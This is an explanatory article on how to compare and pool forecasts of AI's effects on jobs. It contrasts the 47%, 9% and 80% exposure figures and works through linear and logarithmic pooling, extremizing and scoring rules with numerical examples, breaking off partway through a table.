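# Combining AI Impact Forecasts That Use Different Definitions and Horizons

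## What AI impact forecasts measure and why they differ

An AI impact forecast is an estimate of what artificial intelligence will do to employment, wages, productivity or output. Economists, AI companies and international organisations have published many since the early 2010s, and the numbers vary so widely that readers often want a single figure. Forecast combination methods turn several forecasts of one quantity into a single forecast. They require the forecasts to share a target quantity, defined by exactly what is counted, where, by when, and compared with what. AI forecasts often don't share a target, and some of the best-known numbers are not forecasts.

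### Three well-known figures

Discussions of AI and work often put three percentages side by side: 47%, 9% and 80%.

The first comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read task descriptions for 70 occupations and labelled each occupation as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine traits, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 US occupations was automatable. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 accounted for 47% of US employment in 2010. This figure is a share of jobs, not the probability that any given job will disappear.

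The 9% comes from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They started from Frey and Osborne's scores and kept the 70% cut-off, but rated individual workers using a survey in which people reported the tasks they did. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, yet only 24% of these clerks do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a score of 92%, but only 4% of them work without either. When workers were rated individually, 9% of US jobs passed the cut-off. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, with Korea at 6% and Austria at 12%.

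*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to large language models, and that 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. A task counts as exposed if a model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality.

None of the three studies predicts how many jobs will be lost by a given date. Frey and Osborne wrote of "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two" and did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. Five years later, Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work*, "Our study wasn't even a prediction." Arntz and colleagues warned readers not to equate jobs at risk with expected job losses. Eloundou and colleagues declined to predict when the technology would develop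 or spread, and their measure does not separate tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it replaces one. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, call such scores "signals, not forecasts".

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* partly tests the older figures. It followed 21 countries and found that employment grew in all of them. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and by 18% in low-risk jobs. The OECD later noted that countries with higher risk in 2012 did not have slower job growth up to 2019. The scores therefore had some value for ranking occupations, but would have been badly wrong as a count of jobs about to disappear.

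### The steps from exposure to employment

Between what AI could do and how many people have work there are several steps, and a forecast may stop at any of them.

- Exposure: the degree to which AI could do or speed up the tasks in a job, whether or not anyone uses it or loses work.
- Adoption: firms and workers actually using AI for those tasks.
- Displacement: workers losing their jobs because of AI, counted before any new jobs they find. This is a gross figure.
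- Transition: a worker's move to another job or occupation, with or without a spell of unemployment.
- Net employment change: the difference AI makes to the total number of people in work, once new jobs and hires are in the sum.

A hypothetical occupation with 1,000 workers shows how exposure, labor savings and job losses can differ. AI could halve the time needed for tasks that fill half the workers' day, so exposure is 50%. If firms use AI on a third of those tasks, they save 1,000 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 83 workers' time. Whether 83 people lose their jobs depends on demand and how employers respond. If the service gets cheaper and customers buy about 9% more of it, the firms still need all 1,000 workers. If customers buy no more, employers might not replace people who retire, and employment would fall by 83 without anyone being displaced.

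In March 2026, economists at the AI company Anthropic estimated that language models could theoretically handle 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while observed work-related use of Claude, the company's own model, covered 33%. Legal limits, missing software and the need for human checking all slow adoption. For example, a model could in principle speed up the pharmacy task of authorising drug refills, but the economists had never seen Claude perform it. Part of the gap arises because the usage measure leaves out other companies' models and gives half weight to use that assists a worker. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) notes that conversation logs also partly reflect which occupations a platform attracts, and warns against treating observed use as displacement.

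The word "displacement" can mean different things. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, relates AI use to "task displacement", which concerns the tasks within a job, so a worker may hand over several tasks to AI and stay employed.

Most studies comparing occupations more and less exposed to generative AI have found no clear fall in employment. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) examines how large an effect those studies could have missed. It reports that employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their work hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Its benchmark is the extreme case in which every saved hour becomes lost employment. In one re-estimated comparison, that case corresponds to a response of 0.36 per unit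 of AI time, and the data allow anything up to 0.39, so the finding of no clear effect cannot exclude even full conversion. The calculation assumes that AI hours rise in proportion to measured exposure and that all occupations respond alike, and neither is established. Even with these limits, it shows that "no detectable effect" is not a forecast of zero.

The choice of outcome matters as much. Anthropic's economists found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. In the same survey, people aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this result was barely statistically significant. Both findings can be true because someone who isn't hired for a new job has not been displaced, and may go back to school or stay in an old job without being counted as unemployed.

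The last step, to net employment, has the least evidence. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a literature review, finds that most studies look at job loss and change while few assess job creation, which makes a net figure hard to produce. New tasks and higher demand from lower prices can offset job losses. But displaced workers also face unemployment, mismatched skills and slow moves between jobs, which a net figure of zero would not show.

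### A checklist for comparing two forecasts

Before combining two numbers it is worth asking nine questions of each. Here they are with answers for the 47% and the 80%.

| Item | Question | Frey and Osborne: 47% | Eloundou and colleagues: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tasks, jobs or workers? | Jobs, each with its occupation's score | Workers, by the tasks of their occupation |
| Threshold | What gets a unit into the count? | Automation probability above 0.7 | At least 10% of tasks exposed |
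| Gross or net | Does it subtract new jobs? | Counts no losses, so neither | Counts no losses, so neither |
| Comparison case | Compared with what? | The 2010 mix of jobs, held fixed | The same task without a language model |
| Country | Where? | United States | United States |
| Horizon | By when? | Unspecified, "perhaps a decade or two" | None |
| Condition | What must hold? | Enough data for machines to learn the tasks | Developers build further software for some tasks |
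| Vintage | Made when, with which AI in view? | 2013, machine learning and mobile robots | 2023, language models of the GPT-4 period |
| Kind of number | Share, probability, growth rate or level? | Share of jobs above a probability | Share of workers above a share of tasks |

The 80% figure in "GPTs are GPTs" (Eloundou et al., 2023) is not an update of the 47% figure in "The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013), because the two have only the country, the United States, in common. The 47% is the share of employment in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. The 80% is the share of workers who could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by large language models, with no timeline given. The workers most affected also differ, since Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation fall as wages rise, while exposure in Eloundou and colleagues' data tends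 to rise with pay.

An estimate can change greatly depending on what it counts. The share of workers with over half their tasks exposed was 3% when Eloundou and colleagues counted language models alone, 19% when they gave half weight to tasks needing extra software, and as much as 49% when they counted those tasks in full.

Forecasts often omit the baseline. "Two million fewer jobs by 2035" could mean two million fewer than today, or two million fewer than there would have been without AI. If the economy would otherwise have added five million jobs, the second reading means that employment grows by three million. Anthropic's unemployment study uses workers unexposed to AI as the baseline for exposed workers, so an equal rise in unemployment in both groups would not show up as an effect of AI.

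Studies also differ in whether they report annual rates or total change over a period. Growth of 6% between 2012 and 2019 is a total over seven years, or roughly 0.8% a year. Comparing the 6% directly with another study's annual rate would overstate growth by a factor of about seven.

### Three different operations

People use "averaging forecasts" for at least three procedures, which need different inputs.

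The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average their point estimates, or single best guesses. If one forecaster expects unemployment of 4% in a given year and another expects 8%, the average is 6%. This works only when the forecasts estimate the same quantity. If forecasts of 47%, 9% and 80% measure different things, their mean of about 45% doesn't estimate anything.

The second is to pool probabilities of one event. Some pooling formulas first convert each probability to odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 80%, for example, is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or odds of four to one. Near 0% and 100%, a small change in probability changes the odds by a large factor. Moving from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, from 49 to one to 99 to one. Formulas that use odds therefore give more influence to forecasters who are nearly certain.

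Any formula for combining forecasts requires them to be about the same event. "Unemployment passes 10% before 2030" and "unemployment passes 10% before 2040" are different events, so a 30% forecast for each does not indicate agreement. Frey and Osborne's 702 automation probabilities are hard to combine with other forecasts because the event has no date. They noted that one can judge whether an occupation was truly automatable only after it has been automated, at some indeterminate point in the future.

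The third operation pools probability distributions over the same quantity. A distribution divides 100% among all the values the quantity might take. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that AI displaces fewer than one million workers by 2035, 50% to one to five million, and 30% to more than five million. Two forecasters with the same best guess can have distributions of very different widths, and averaging only their best guesses discards that difference.

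Averaging point estimates can produce a forecast that nobody holds. If one forecaster is nearly sure that displacement will be close to one million and another is nearly sure of ten million, their point estimates average 5.5 million, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions instead gives one cluster near one million and another near ten million, which better represents what they believe.

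### Real and apparent disagreement

An analyst can check whether two forecasters disagree about the world by restating both forecasts for the same target quantity and seeing how much they still differ.

Part of the gap between the 47% and 9% estimates comes from counting only jobs with more than a 70% chance of being automatable. If ten jobs each had a 69% chance, none would be counted, although about seven would be expected to be automatable. When Arntz and colleagues let tasks vary within occupations, scores near the extremes moved towards the middle, and many fell below the threshold. The count can therefore fall much further than the average score. A later OECD estimate is also sensitive to the threshold. It put 14% of jobs above 70%, but Osborne and Frey pointed out that another 32% lay between 50% and 70%. With a 50% threshold, the headline figure would have been 46%.

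Part of the disagreement would remain even if both sides used the same definitions. Osborne and Frey doubt that tasks vary much within an occupation, since a cashier's job is much the same everywhere. They also expect firms to simplify work so that machines can do it. They point out that farm labourers' tasks varied with soil and weather in 1900, yet nearly all farms in rich countries got tractors. This is a claim about how employers behave, so changing the definitions won't settle it. Osborne and Frey also object that Arntz and colleagues included workers' sex, education and income in their model, which makes a taxi driver with a doctorate look safer from self-driving cars than one without. This is a good objection, but it doesn't affect the survey evidence about what bookkeepers and shop staff do all day.

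Sometimes two numbers look like competing estimates of the same effect but cannot be converted to a common scale. Meng and Chen cite a 19% employment gap for Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations and, from a different study, a 12.4% decline for those aged 22 to 24 in detailed groups of industries and states. They did not convert either estimate because the information needed to match the populations and weights was missing. Such differences are common. The research group Equitable Growth, in *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, notes that exposure studies report positive, negative and neutral effects on employment, and that some track firms while others track workers.

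Estimates can differ even when they use the same definition. Lund and colleagues describe a test in which three newer AI models applied the definition from *GPTs are GPTs* to the same kinds of work. Their average exposure estimates differed 3.6-fold because they interpreted the definition differently.

Disagreement about the world is clearest when forecasters answer identical questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that differing views on how highly capable AI would affect the economy explained more of the spread in experts' answers than differing views on how fast AI will progress.

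## Linear and logarithmic pooling

Analysts have two standard formulas for combining forecasters' differing probabilities for the same question into a single number. The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities. The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The two often give similar results, but they diverge when one source is nearly certain or when two sources are each confident of a different answer.

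### The formulas

Give each of n sources a weight, w₁ to wₙ. No weight is negative, and together they sum to one. If source 1 gives a yes-or-no event the probability p₁, source 2 gives it p₂ and so on, the linear pool is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The logarithmic pool works on odds:

p/(1 − p) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × [p₂/(1 − p₂)]^w₂ × … × [pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^wₙ

With equal weights, logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is the nth root of the product of the n odds. Averaging the logarithms of the odds ("log odds") and converting back to odds gives the same result.

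For a quantity, such as the share of workers displaced by 2035, each source supplies a whole distribution. Write f₁(x) for the density that source 1 gives to the value x. Then the linear pool is

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

and the logarithmic pool is

f(x) = c × f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ

where c is whatever number makes the total probability equal one. The odds formula is the special case with two outcomes. "Yes" gets c times the product of the pᵢ^wᵢ, "no" gets c times the product of the (1 − pᵢ)^wᵢ, and c cancels when one divides the first by the second.

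Ideally, weights reflect forecasters' track records. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), for example, pools forecasts from several language models with both formulas and learns the coefficients from the models' past forecasts. Few forecasts of AI's economic effects have come due, so analysts usually have to use equal weights or choose weights by judgement.

### One event

Suppose one source gives a 1% chance that unemployment passes 10% before 2030, and another gives 50%. With equal weights, the linear pool is (1% + 50%)/2 = 25.5%.

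The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1/99 for 1% and 1 for 50%. That mean is √(1/99 × 1) ≈ 0.1005, which converts to a probability of 0.1005/1.1005, or about 9.1%.

If the first source becomes much more certain and lowers its forecast to 0.01%, the linear pool barely moves, from 25.5% to 25.0%, while the logarithmic pool falls from 9.1% to 1.0%. Weights also affect both pools. With three quarters of the weight on the source that forecast 50%, the original pair pools to 37.8% linearly and 24.1% logarithmically.

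Whether the gap matters depends on the decision. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) proved that with two equally weighted sources, both rules always give results on the same side of 50%. So anyone who acts only when an event is more likely than not can use either. But a government might reasonably start preparing for mass unemployment at a 15% chance, in which case the linear result of 25.5% would trigger preparations but the logarithmic result of 9.1% would not.

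### One quantity

Suppose sources A and B each forecast the share of workers displaced with a normal distribution (a bell curve), centred on 3% for A and 9% for B. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so each source gives about a 95% probability that the share is within 2 points of its best guess.

The equal-weight linear pool keeps both bell curves at half height. It has a peak near 3%, another near 9%, and almost nothing at 6%, where the density is about a forty-fifth of its value at the peaks. The mean is 6%. The variance is the average of the two variances plus the variance of the two means:

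1 + [(3 − 6)² + (9 − 6)²]/2 = 1 + 9 = 10

The standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2 points. Of the variance of 10, 9 comes from the sources' disagreement. In a three-source example in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), the pool's variance likewise equals the sources' common variance plus a term that grows with the squared gaps between their means.

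For the logarithmic pool, drop the constants and write A's density as exp(−(x − 3)²/2) and B's as exp(−(x − 9)²/2). The square root of their product is

exp(−[(x − 3)² + (x − 9)²]/4)

Expanding the bracket gives

(x − 3)² + (x − 9)² = 2x² − 24x + 90 = 2(x − 6)² + 18

so the pooled density is proportional to

exp(−(x − 6)²/2) × exp(−4.5)

The last factor doesn't contain x, so rescaling removes it and leaves a normal distribution with mean 6% and standard deviation 1.

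| | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of 4% to 8% | Chance above 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 3% | 1 | 16% | Almost 0 |
| Source B | 9% | 1 | 16% | 84% |
| Linear pool | 6% | 3.2 | 16% | 42% |
| Logarithmic pool | 6% | 1 | 95% | 2% |

The logarithmic pool assigns 95% probability to a range to which each source assigned 16%. It is also no wider than either source. If B's forecast were centered on 30% instead of 9%, the pool's center would move to 16.5%, but its standard deviation would still be 1. The disagreement is reflected in the factor exp(−4.5), about 0.011, which the rescaling removes. This factor is 1 when the forecasts are identical and near zero when they hardly overlap, so an analyst who uses this rule should check it before discarding it.

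If the sources differ in confidence, the logarithmic pool gives more influence to the more confident one. Suppose B's standard deviation is 3 instead of 1. The logarithmic pool counts each source in proportion to its weight divided by its variance, so the result is a normal distribution with mean 3.6% and standard deviation 1.3. The linear pool still has mean 6%, with a standard deviation of 3.7. A narrow published range therefore gives a source more influence under the logarithmic rule, whether or not the range is justified.

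### Splitting and merging outcomes

In a linear pool, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the sources gave that event, not on how the other possibilities are divided. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) sets out the classic theorem that, with three or more possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that have this property and also leave unanimous opinions unchanged.

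With logarithmic pooling, the pooled probability of an outcome can depend on how the other outcomes are divided. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, give the example of two forecasters who both put the chance of no rain at 1/2. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other reverses these. Pooling over "rain" and "no rain" gives a 50% chance of no rain, but pooling over all three outcomes gives about 51.5%. Because the forecasters disagree about heavy and light rain, the geometric means of those probabilities sum to less than 1/2, and rescaling all three outcomes to sum to 1 raises the chance of no rain above 1/2.

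The discrepancy is small in that example, but it can be much larger. Suppose the event of interest is that more than 8% of workers are displaced. Pooling the two full distributions logarithmically gives this event a probability of 2.3%. Applying the same rule to the sources' probabilities for the event, which are about 0.00003% and 84%, gives 0.12%. The answers differ by a factor of 18, even though the sources and the question are the same. The linear pool gives 42% either way.

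An analyst using the logarithmic rule should therefore pool once, over the most detailed set of outcomes available, and derive every other probability from the result. Pooling a series of thresholds or dates separately can produce inconsistent probabilities.

### The order of updating and pooling

The logarithmic pool handles new evidence better than the linear pool. In the example with forecasts of 1% and 50%, suppose a jobs report comes out that is four times as likely if unemployment is going to pass 10% as if it isn't. If both sources accept that ratio, each multiplies its odds by four, which raises the 1% forecast to 3.9% and the 50% forecast to 80%.

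The logarithmic pool of the new forecasts is 28.7%. Pooling the old forecasts first gives 9.1%, and multiplying those odds by four again gives 28.7%. The linear pool depends on the order, giving 41.9% if the forecasts are updated before averaging and 57.8% if they are averaged first.

The linear pool lacks the property that statisticians call external Bayesianity. The logarithmic pool has this property. If L(x) is the likelihood of the evidence when the outcome is x, updating multiplies each source's probability for x by L(x). This multiplies the pool by L(x)^w₁ × … × L(x)^wₙ, which equals L(x) because the weights sum to one. Dietrich and List point out that if a rule lacks the property, someone who controls when information is released could change the group's conclusion by releasing it before or after the pooling.

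Elkin and Pettigrew are less troubled. They imagine two equally expert racegoers, one who thought it likely that a horse had won yesterday and one who thought it unlikely. When they learn that the horse did win, the racegoer who expected this gains a better track record, so it is odd to insist that the two keep equal weights. By a theorem of Howard Raiffa, the right adjustment for a linear pool is to multiply each source's weight by the probability it had given to the new evidence, then rescale the weights.

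This works in the unemployment example. Suppose the jobs report had an 80% chance of appearing if unemployment was going to pass 10%, and a 20% chance otherwise. The source at 1% would have given the report a probability of 20.6%, and the source at 50% would have given it 50%. Their weights therefore shift from 50/50 to about 29/71, and the linear pool of the updated forecasts becomes 57.8%, the same as pooling first and then updating. So the linear pool's problem with new evidence comes from holding the weights fixed. Analysts mostly hold them fixed because published forecasts seldom include probabilities for next year's data.

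### Zero probabilities

If any source with positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the product in the logarithmic rule is zero, and so is the pooled probability, regardless of the other forecasts. For example, pooling forecasts of 0% and 50% with equal weights gives 0% under the logarithmic rule and 25% under the linear rule.

Logarithmic pooling can cause problems when forecasts come as a band with no stated probability outside it. Suppose an analyst reads "2% to 6%" and "5% to 12%" as uniform distributions with zero probability outside each band. The logarithmic pool is then a uniform distribution from 5% to 6%, which is much narrower than either band, although neither author claimed to know that much. If the bands don't overlap at all, the logarithmic pool doesn't exist, because every value has zero probability under at least one of the distributions. Dietrich and List avoid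 this problem by allowing only sources that give every possible outcome some probability.

Replacing each zero with a small number makes the pooled result depend on the number chosen. The 0% and 50% pool to 3.1% with a floor of 0.1%, but to 0.1% with a floor of one in a million. It is better to ask whether the source really meant zero, or to give the band tails before pooling it.

### Underconfidence and extremizing

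A source is well calibrated if the events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Averaging the forecasts of two well-calibrated sources generally produces forecasts that are not well calibrated.

A linear pool can be underconfident even when every forecaster in it is perfectly calibrated. For example, one forecaster might give 10% on half of a set of questions and 90% on the other half, with the events happening 10% and 90% of the time. A second forecaster knows only that half of all the events happen, and gives 50% every time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their equally weighted linear pool gives 30% and 70%, because the second forecaster's 50% pulls the average toward the middle.

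Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved a general version for full distributions in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. If each source has the right amount of spread and the sources don't always agree, any linear pool that gives all of them positive weight is too spread out. In the three-source case from *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, the pool's stated variance averages about 4.2, while its squared error averages about 2.8.

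The same theorem helps explain why linear pooling often does well in practice. Forecasters frequently give ranges that are too narrow, and the pool's extra spread compensates. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites theoretical and empirical support for this. Whether the extra spread is a fault therefore depends on the sources. AI forecasts have few outcomes to check them against, so there is little evidence on whether their ranges are too narrow or too wide.

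The logarithmic pool is also underconfident in the two-forecaster case. It gives 25% and 75%, which is better than 30% and 70% but still short of 10% and 90%. The usual remedy is extremizing, which means pushing the pooled probability away from 50%. In its most common form one multiplies the average log odds by a factor greater than one:

pooled log odds = γ × (average of the sources' log odds)

With γ = 2 the two-forecaster case comes out exactly right, at 10% and 90%.

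The paper *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains why averages tend to need moving further from 50%. One reason is that probabilities are bounded. Someone whose honest view is 97% can err upwards by at most 3 points but downwards by much more, so random mistakes pull the average towards 50%. This affects averages of probabilities but not the median, and arguably not the average of log odds.

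The other reason affects all three. A sensible forecaster who knows that others have information they lack will make a less confident forecast. If several forecasters have different evidence pointing the same way, the group has better grounds for confidence than any member, but no average of their forecasts will reflect this.

Tammet and colleagues give the exact answer for two calibrated sources with independent evidence and a common starting probability, or prior, of π:

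combined odds = (odds from source 1) × (odds from source 2) × (1 − π)/π

If the prior is 50%, the last factor is 1 and the odds multiply. Two forecasts of 80% then combine to 94%, while the linear and logarithmic pools would both give 80%. This is the same as extremizing with γ = 2.

Standard extremizing can push the wrong way when the prior is not 50%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25%. If they started from 50%, each has found evidence against the event, and the combined answer is 10%. If they started from 10%, each has found evidence for it, and the combined answer is 50%. Extremizing with γ = 2 gives 10% in both cases. Many dramatic events in forecasts about AI and work, such as a sudden jump in unemployment, have a low base rate, so a forecast of 25% may already reflect strong evidence in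 favour, in which case pushing it down would be a mistake.

Shared evidence is also a problem. If two economists have read the same five studies and both say 80%, their forecasts don't jointly justify 94%. γ should also be smaller if sources overstate their evidence. Tammet and colleagues show that when two sources with independent evidence and a 50% prior each exaggerate their log odds by a factor of k, the correct γ is 2/k. When k = 2, γ is 1, which gives the plain logarithmic pool.

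### The dispute over a default

Many forecasters recommend the geometric mean of odds as the default for yes-or-no events. They point to external Bayesianity, to its accuracy in several tests on real forecasts, and to its sensitivity to extreme probabilities, which may come from an insider with good data.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against this default, mainly because the pooled probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A commenter suggests rescaling each to a third, but that raises A's probability from 32.5% to 33.3% only because someone also asked about B and C.

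The objection holds for pooling events one at a time. It is weaker against the logarithmic pool of a whole distribution, because the pooled probabilities are normalized to sum to one. Those probabilities still depend on the list of outcomes, as in the rain example.

The essay argues for averaging probabilities because one source may be right without anyone knowing which. If one expert has taken everything into account and the others add nothing, the correct probability is the average of all their probabilities, weighted by the chance that each expert is the one who has. It adds that a single unreliable source can move an average of log odds without limit, whereas probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Decisions also tend to depend on probabilities rather than log odds, so one expert's 3% chance of catastrophe deserves attention even if another says one in a billion.

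Commenters replied with cases that favor logarithmic pooling. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the linear pool is about 1%, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the logarithmic pool is about one in 20 million. The moderate forecast suggests a mistake here, but another commenter noted that on a different question the one person saying one in ten might be the only one who had looked up the facts. Another commenter simulated experts who watch the same unfolding process but stop at different moments. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, so averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings.

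The essay's strongest claim, that averaging log odds is never correct, is overstated. Tammet and colleagues identify conditions under which it is exact, including the case of doubled log odds above. But those conditions are too specific to make averaging log odds a safe default.

### Pooling rules and scoring rules

The dispute is related to how people score forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. The two most common are the quadratic rule, which penalises squared error, and the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) showed in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* that the quadratic rule naturally corresponds to the linear pool and the logarithmic rule to the logarithmic pool.

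Their main theorem concerns the largest improvement a forecaster can guarantee over copying one source chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. For the 1% and 50% forecasts, copying a random source gives an expected squared error of 0.615 if the event happens and 0.125 if it doesn't. Reporting the linear pool of 25.5% gives 0.555 and 0.065, an improvement of 0.060 either way. No other report guarantees as much. Under logarithmic scoring, the best report is 9.1%, which guarantees an improvement of 0.256.

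The theorem provides a consistency check, but it doesn't show that either rule is closer to the truth, since it assumes nothing about how the forecasts relate to the outcome. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are very different under the logarithmic score but nearly the same under the quadratic score. Someone who cares about that difference when grading forecasts has a reason to care about it when pooling them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which restates the result, notes that linear pooling is far more common in practice even though logarithmic pooling often performs better.

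### Shared and private information

Dietrich and List base the choice on what information the sources have. They recommend the logarithmic pool when all the sources have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. If these sources all give the same probability, the pool should return that probability, because their agreement adds no evidence. New information reaches all of them at once, so the result should be the same whether the group updates before or after pooling.

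Suppose every member of a panel starts from the same low probability and moves to 90% on separate, private evidence. The pooled probability should be above 90%, because it combines all their evidence. For this case, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities and correcting for the common prior, as in the formula for two independent sources.

Tammet and colleagues consider two test runs of an AI model, one with 12 failures in 20 tasks and the other with 18 in 20. With a flat prior, each run yields a distribution for the model's true failure rate. The logarithmic pool of the two distributions is the same as the distribution from a single run with 15 failures in 20. Multiplying them instead gives the distribution from a run with 30 failures in 40, which is right if the two runs used different tasks and overconfident if the tasks overlapped.

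Forecasters of AI's effect on jobs mostly fall between these cases. They read many of the same exposure studies and official statistics, but one may also have a company's usage logs and another may have payroll records. Dietrich and List say that neither rule is justified when only part of the group shares some of the information, and that a more complicated formula is needed. Few analysts know enough about which evidence each forecaster used to write that formula.

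Dietrich and List accept the linear pool only on procedural grounds, as a fair representation of what a group's members think. They see no justification for it as a way of using evidence. But they assume throughout that everyone is assigning probabilities to the same events. Forecasts of AI's impact often break that assumption, and the linear pool is then much easier to justify.

### Uncertain definitions

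Suppose a forecasting question asks what share of workers AI will displace by 2035 but doesn't say whether the count is gross or net of new jobs. Source A forecasts a net figure of 3% and source B a gross figure of 9%, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that the judges will use the gross count and a 30% chance that they will use the net count.

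The law of total probability settles how to combine the two:

P(answer above 5%) = P(gross count) × P(above 5%, given gross) + P(net count) × P(above 5%, given net)

This comes to 0.7 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 71%. It is a linear pool whose weights are the probabilities that each definition is the right one, regardless of which source forecasts better. Tammet and colleagues make the same argument with a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, its probability is 55%.

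A logarithmic pool with the same 70/30 weights would be a normal distribution centred on 7.2%, and would put the chance of exceeding 5% at almost 99%. Logarithmic pooling assumes that both sources are forecasting the same number, and it favours values to which both assign reasonable probability. Here the sources forecast different counts and the judges will use only one of them, so the answer will probably be near 3% or near 9% rather than in between.

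Tammet and colleagues simulated the ambiguous-question case using yes-or-no questions with a broad mix of probabilities. The loss from wrongly using the logarithmic pool was only about 0.002 bits per forecast, where one bit corresponds to halving the probability given to what happened. The loss from wrongly multiplying the odds was 0.085 bits. Wrongly using the logarithmic pool does far more harm when the distributions are narrow and widely separated. With equal weights, if the answer turned out to be 3% or 9%, the linear pool would have given it about 45 times the density that the logarithmic pool did.

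When several sources use each definition, it makes sense to pool in two stages. The first stage combines the sources that share a definition, using whichever rule suits their information. The second mixes the results linearly, weighting each by the chance that its definition is the right one. The research group Epoch AI has used both pooling rules on forecasts of when machines could do all work.

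Pooling does not help when the forecasts use different definitions and the target quantity's definition is known. If the question clearly asks for gross displacement, the net definition gets zero weight. Averaging in source A's 3% would answer a different question, one where a coin toss decides which definition applies. Source A's forecast may still contain useful information, but someone has to convert it to gross displacement first.

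Suppose the analyst believes that new jobs will replace two thirds of the jobs lost. A net loss of 3% then implies a gross loss of 9%, and the standard deviation triples to 3 points. After this translation, both sources' forecasts are centred on 9%, and so are both pools, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the linear pool and 1.3 for the logarithmic one. Pooling the original numbers with equal weights gave 6% under either rule. If the analyst thinks it equally likely that new jobs will replace only half of those lost, source A's forecast becomes an even mixture of two distributions, one centred on 9% and the other on 6%.

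## The track record of combined forecasts

For more than fifty years, researchers have tested combined forecasts on economic statistics, geopolitical events, football games and epidemics. A combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it, and simple averages often do as well as elaborate weighting schemes. Most of this evidence comes from short-range forecasts of one well-defined quantity, so it applies only in part to forecasts of AI's effects over years or decades.

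### Why averaging helps

In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton visited a competition where people guessed the weight of an ox. The review *Forecast combinations* reports that the median of 787 guesses was within nine pounds of the true weight. Some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled out.

For squared errors there is an exact formula for how much cancels:

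squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose AI displaces 6% of workers. Forecasts of 4% and 10% miss by 2 and 4 points, so their average squared error is 10. Their variance is 9, and their average of 7% has a squared error of 1. Forecasts of 8% and 10% also miss by 2 and 4 points, but both are too high. Their variance is only 1, and their average of 9% has a squared error of 9.

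Because the variance of the forecasts can't be negative, the squared error of their average is never larger than the average of their squared errors. This holds for any outcome, as long as all the forecasts are of the same quantity. The guarantee is modest because it only compares the average with a forecaster picked at random. The best forecaster may still do better than the average, but relying on that forecaster instead requires identifying them in advance.

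How much one can expect to gain depends on whether the forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. Take n unbiased forecasts whose errors all have variance σ², with a correlation of r between the errors of any two. The error variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r]/n

An average of m independent forecasts would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent forecasts, a measure that Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler set out in 1985:

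effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

| Forecasts | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
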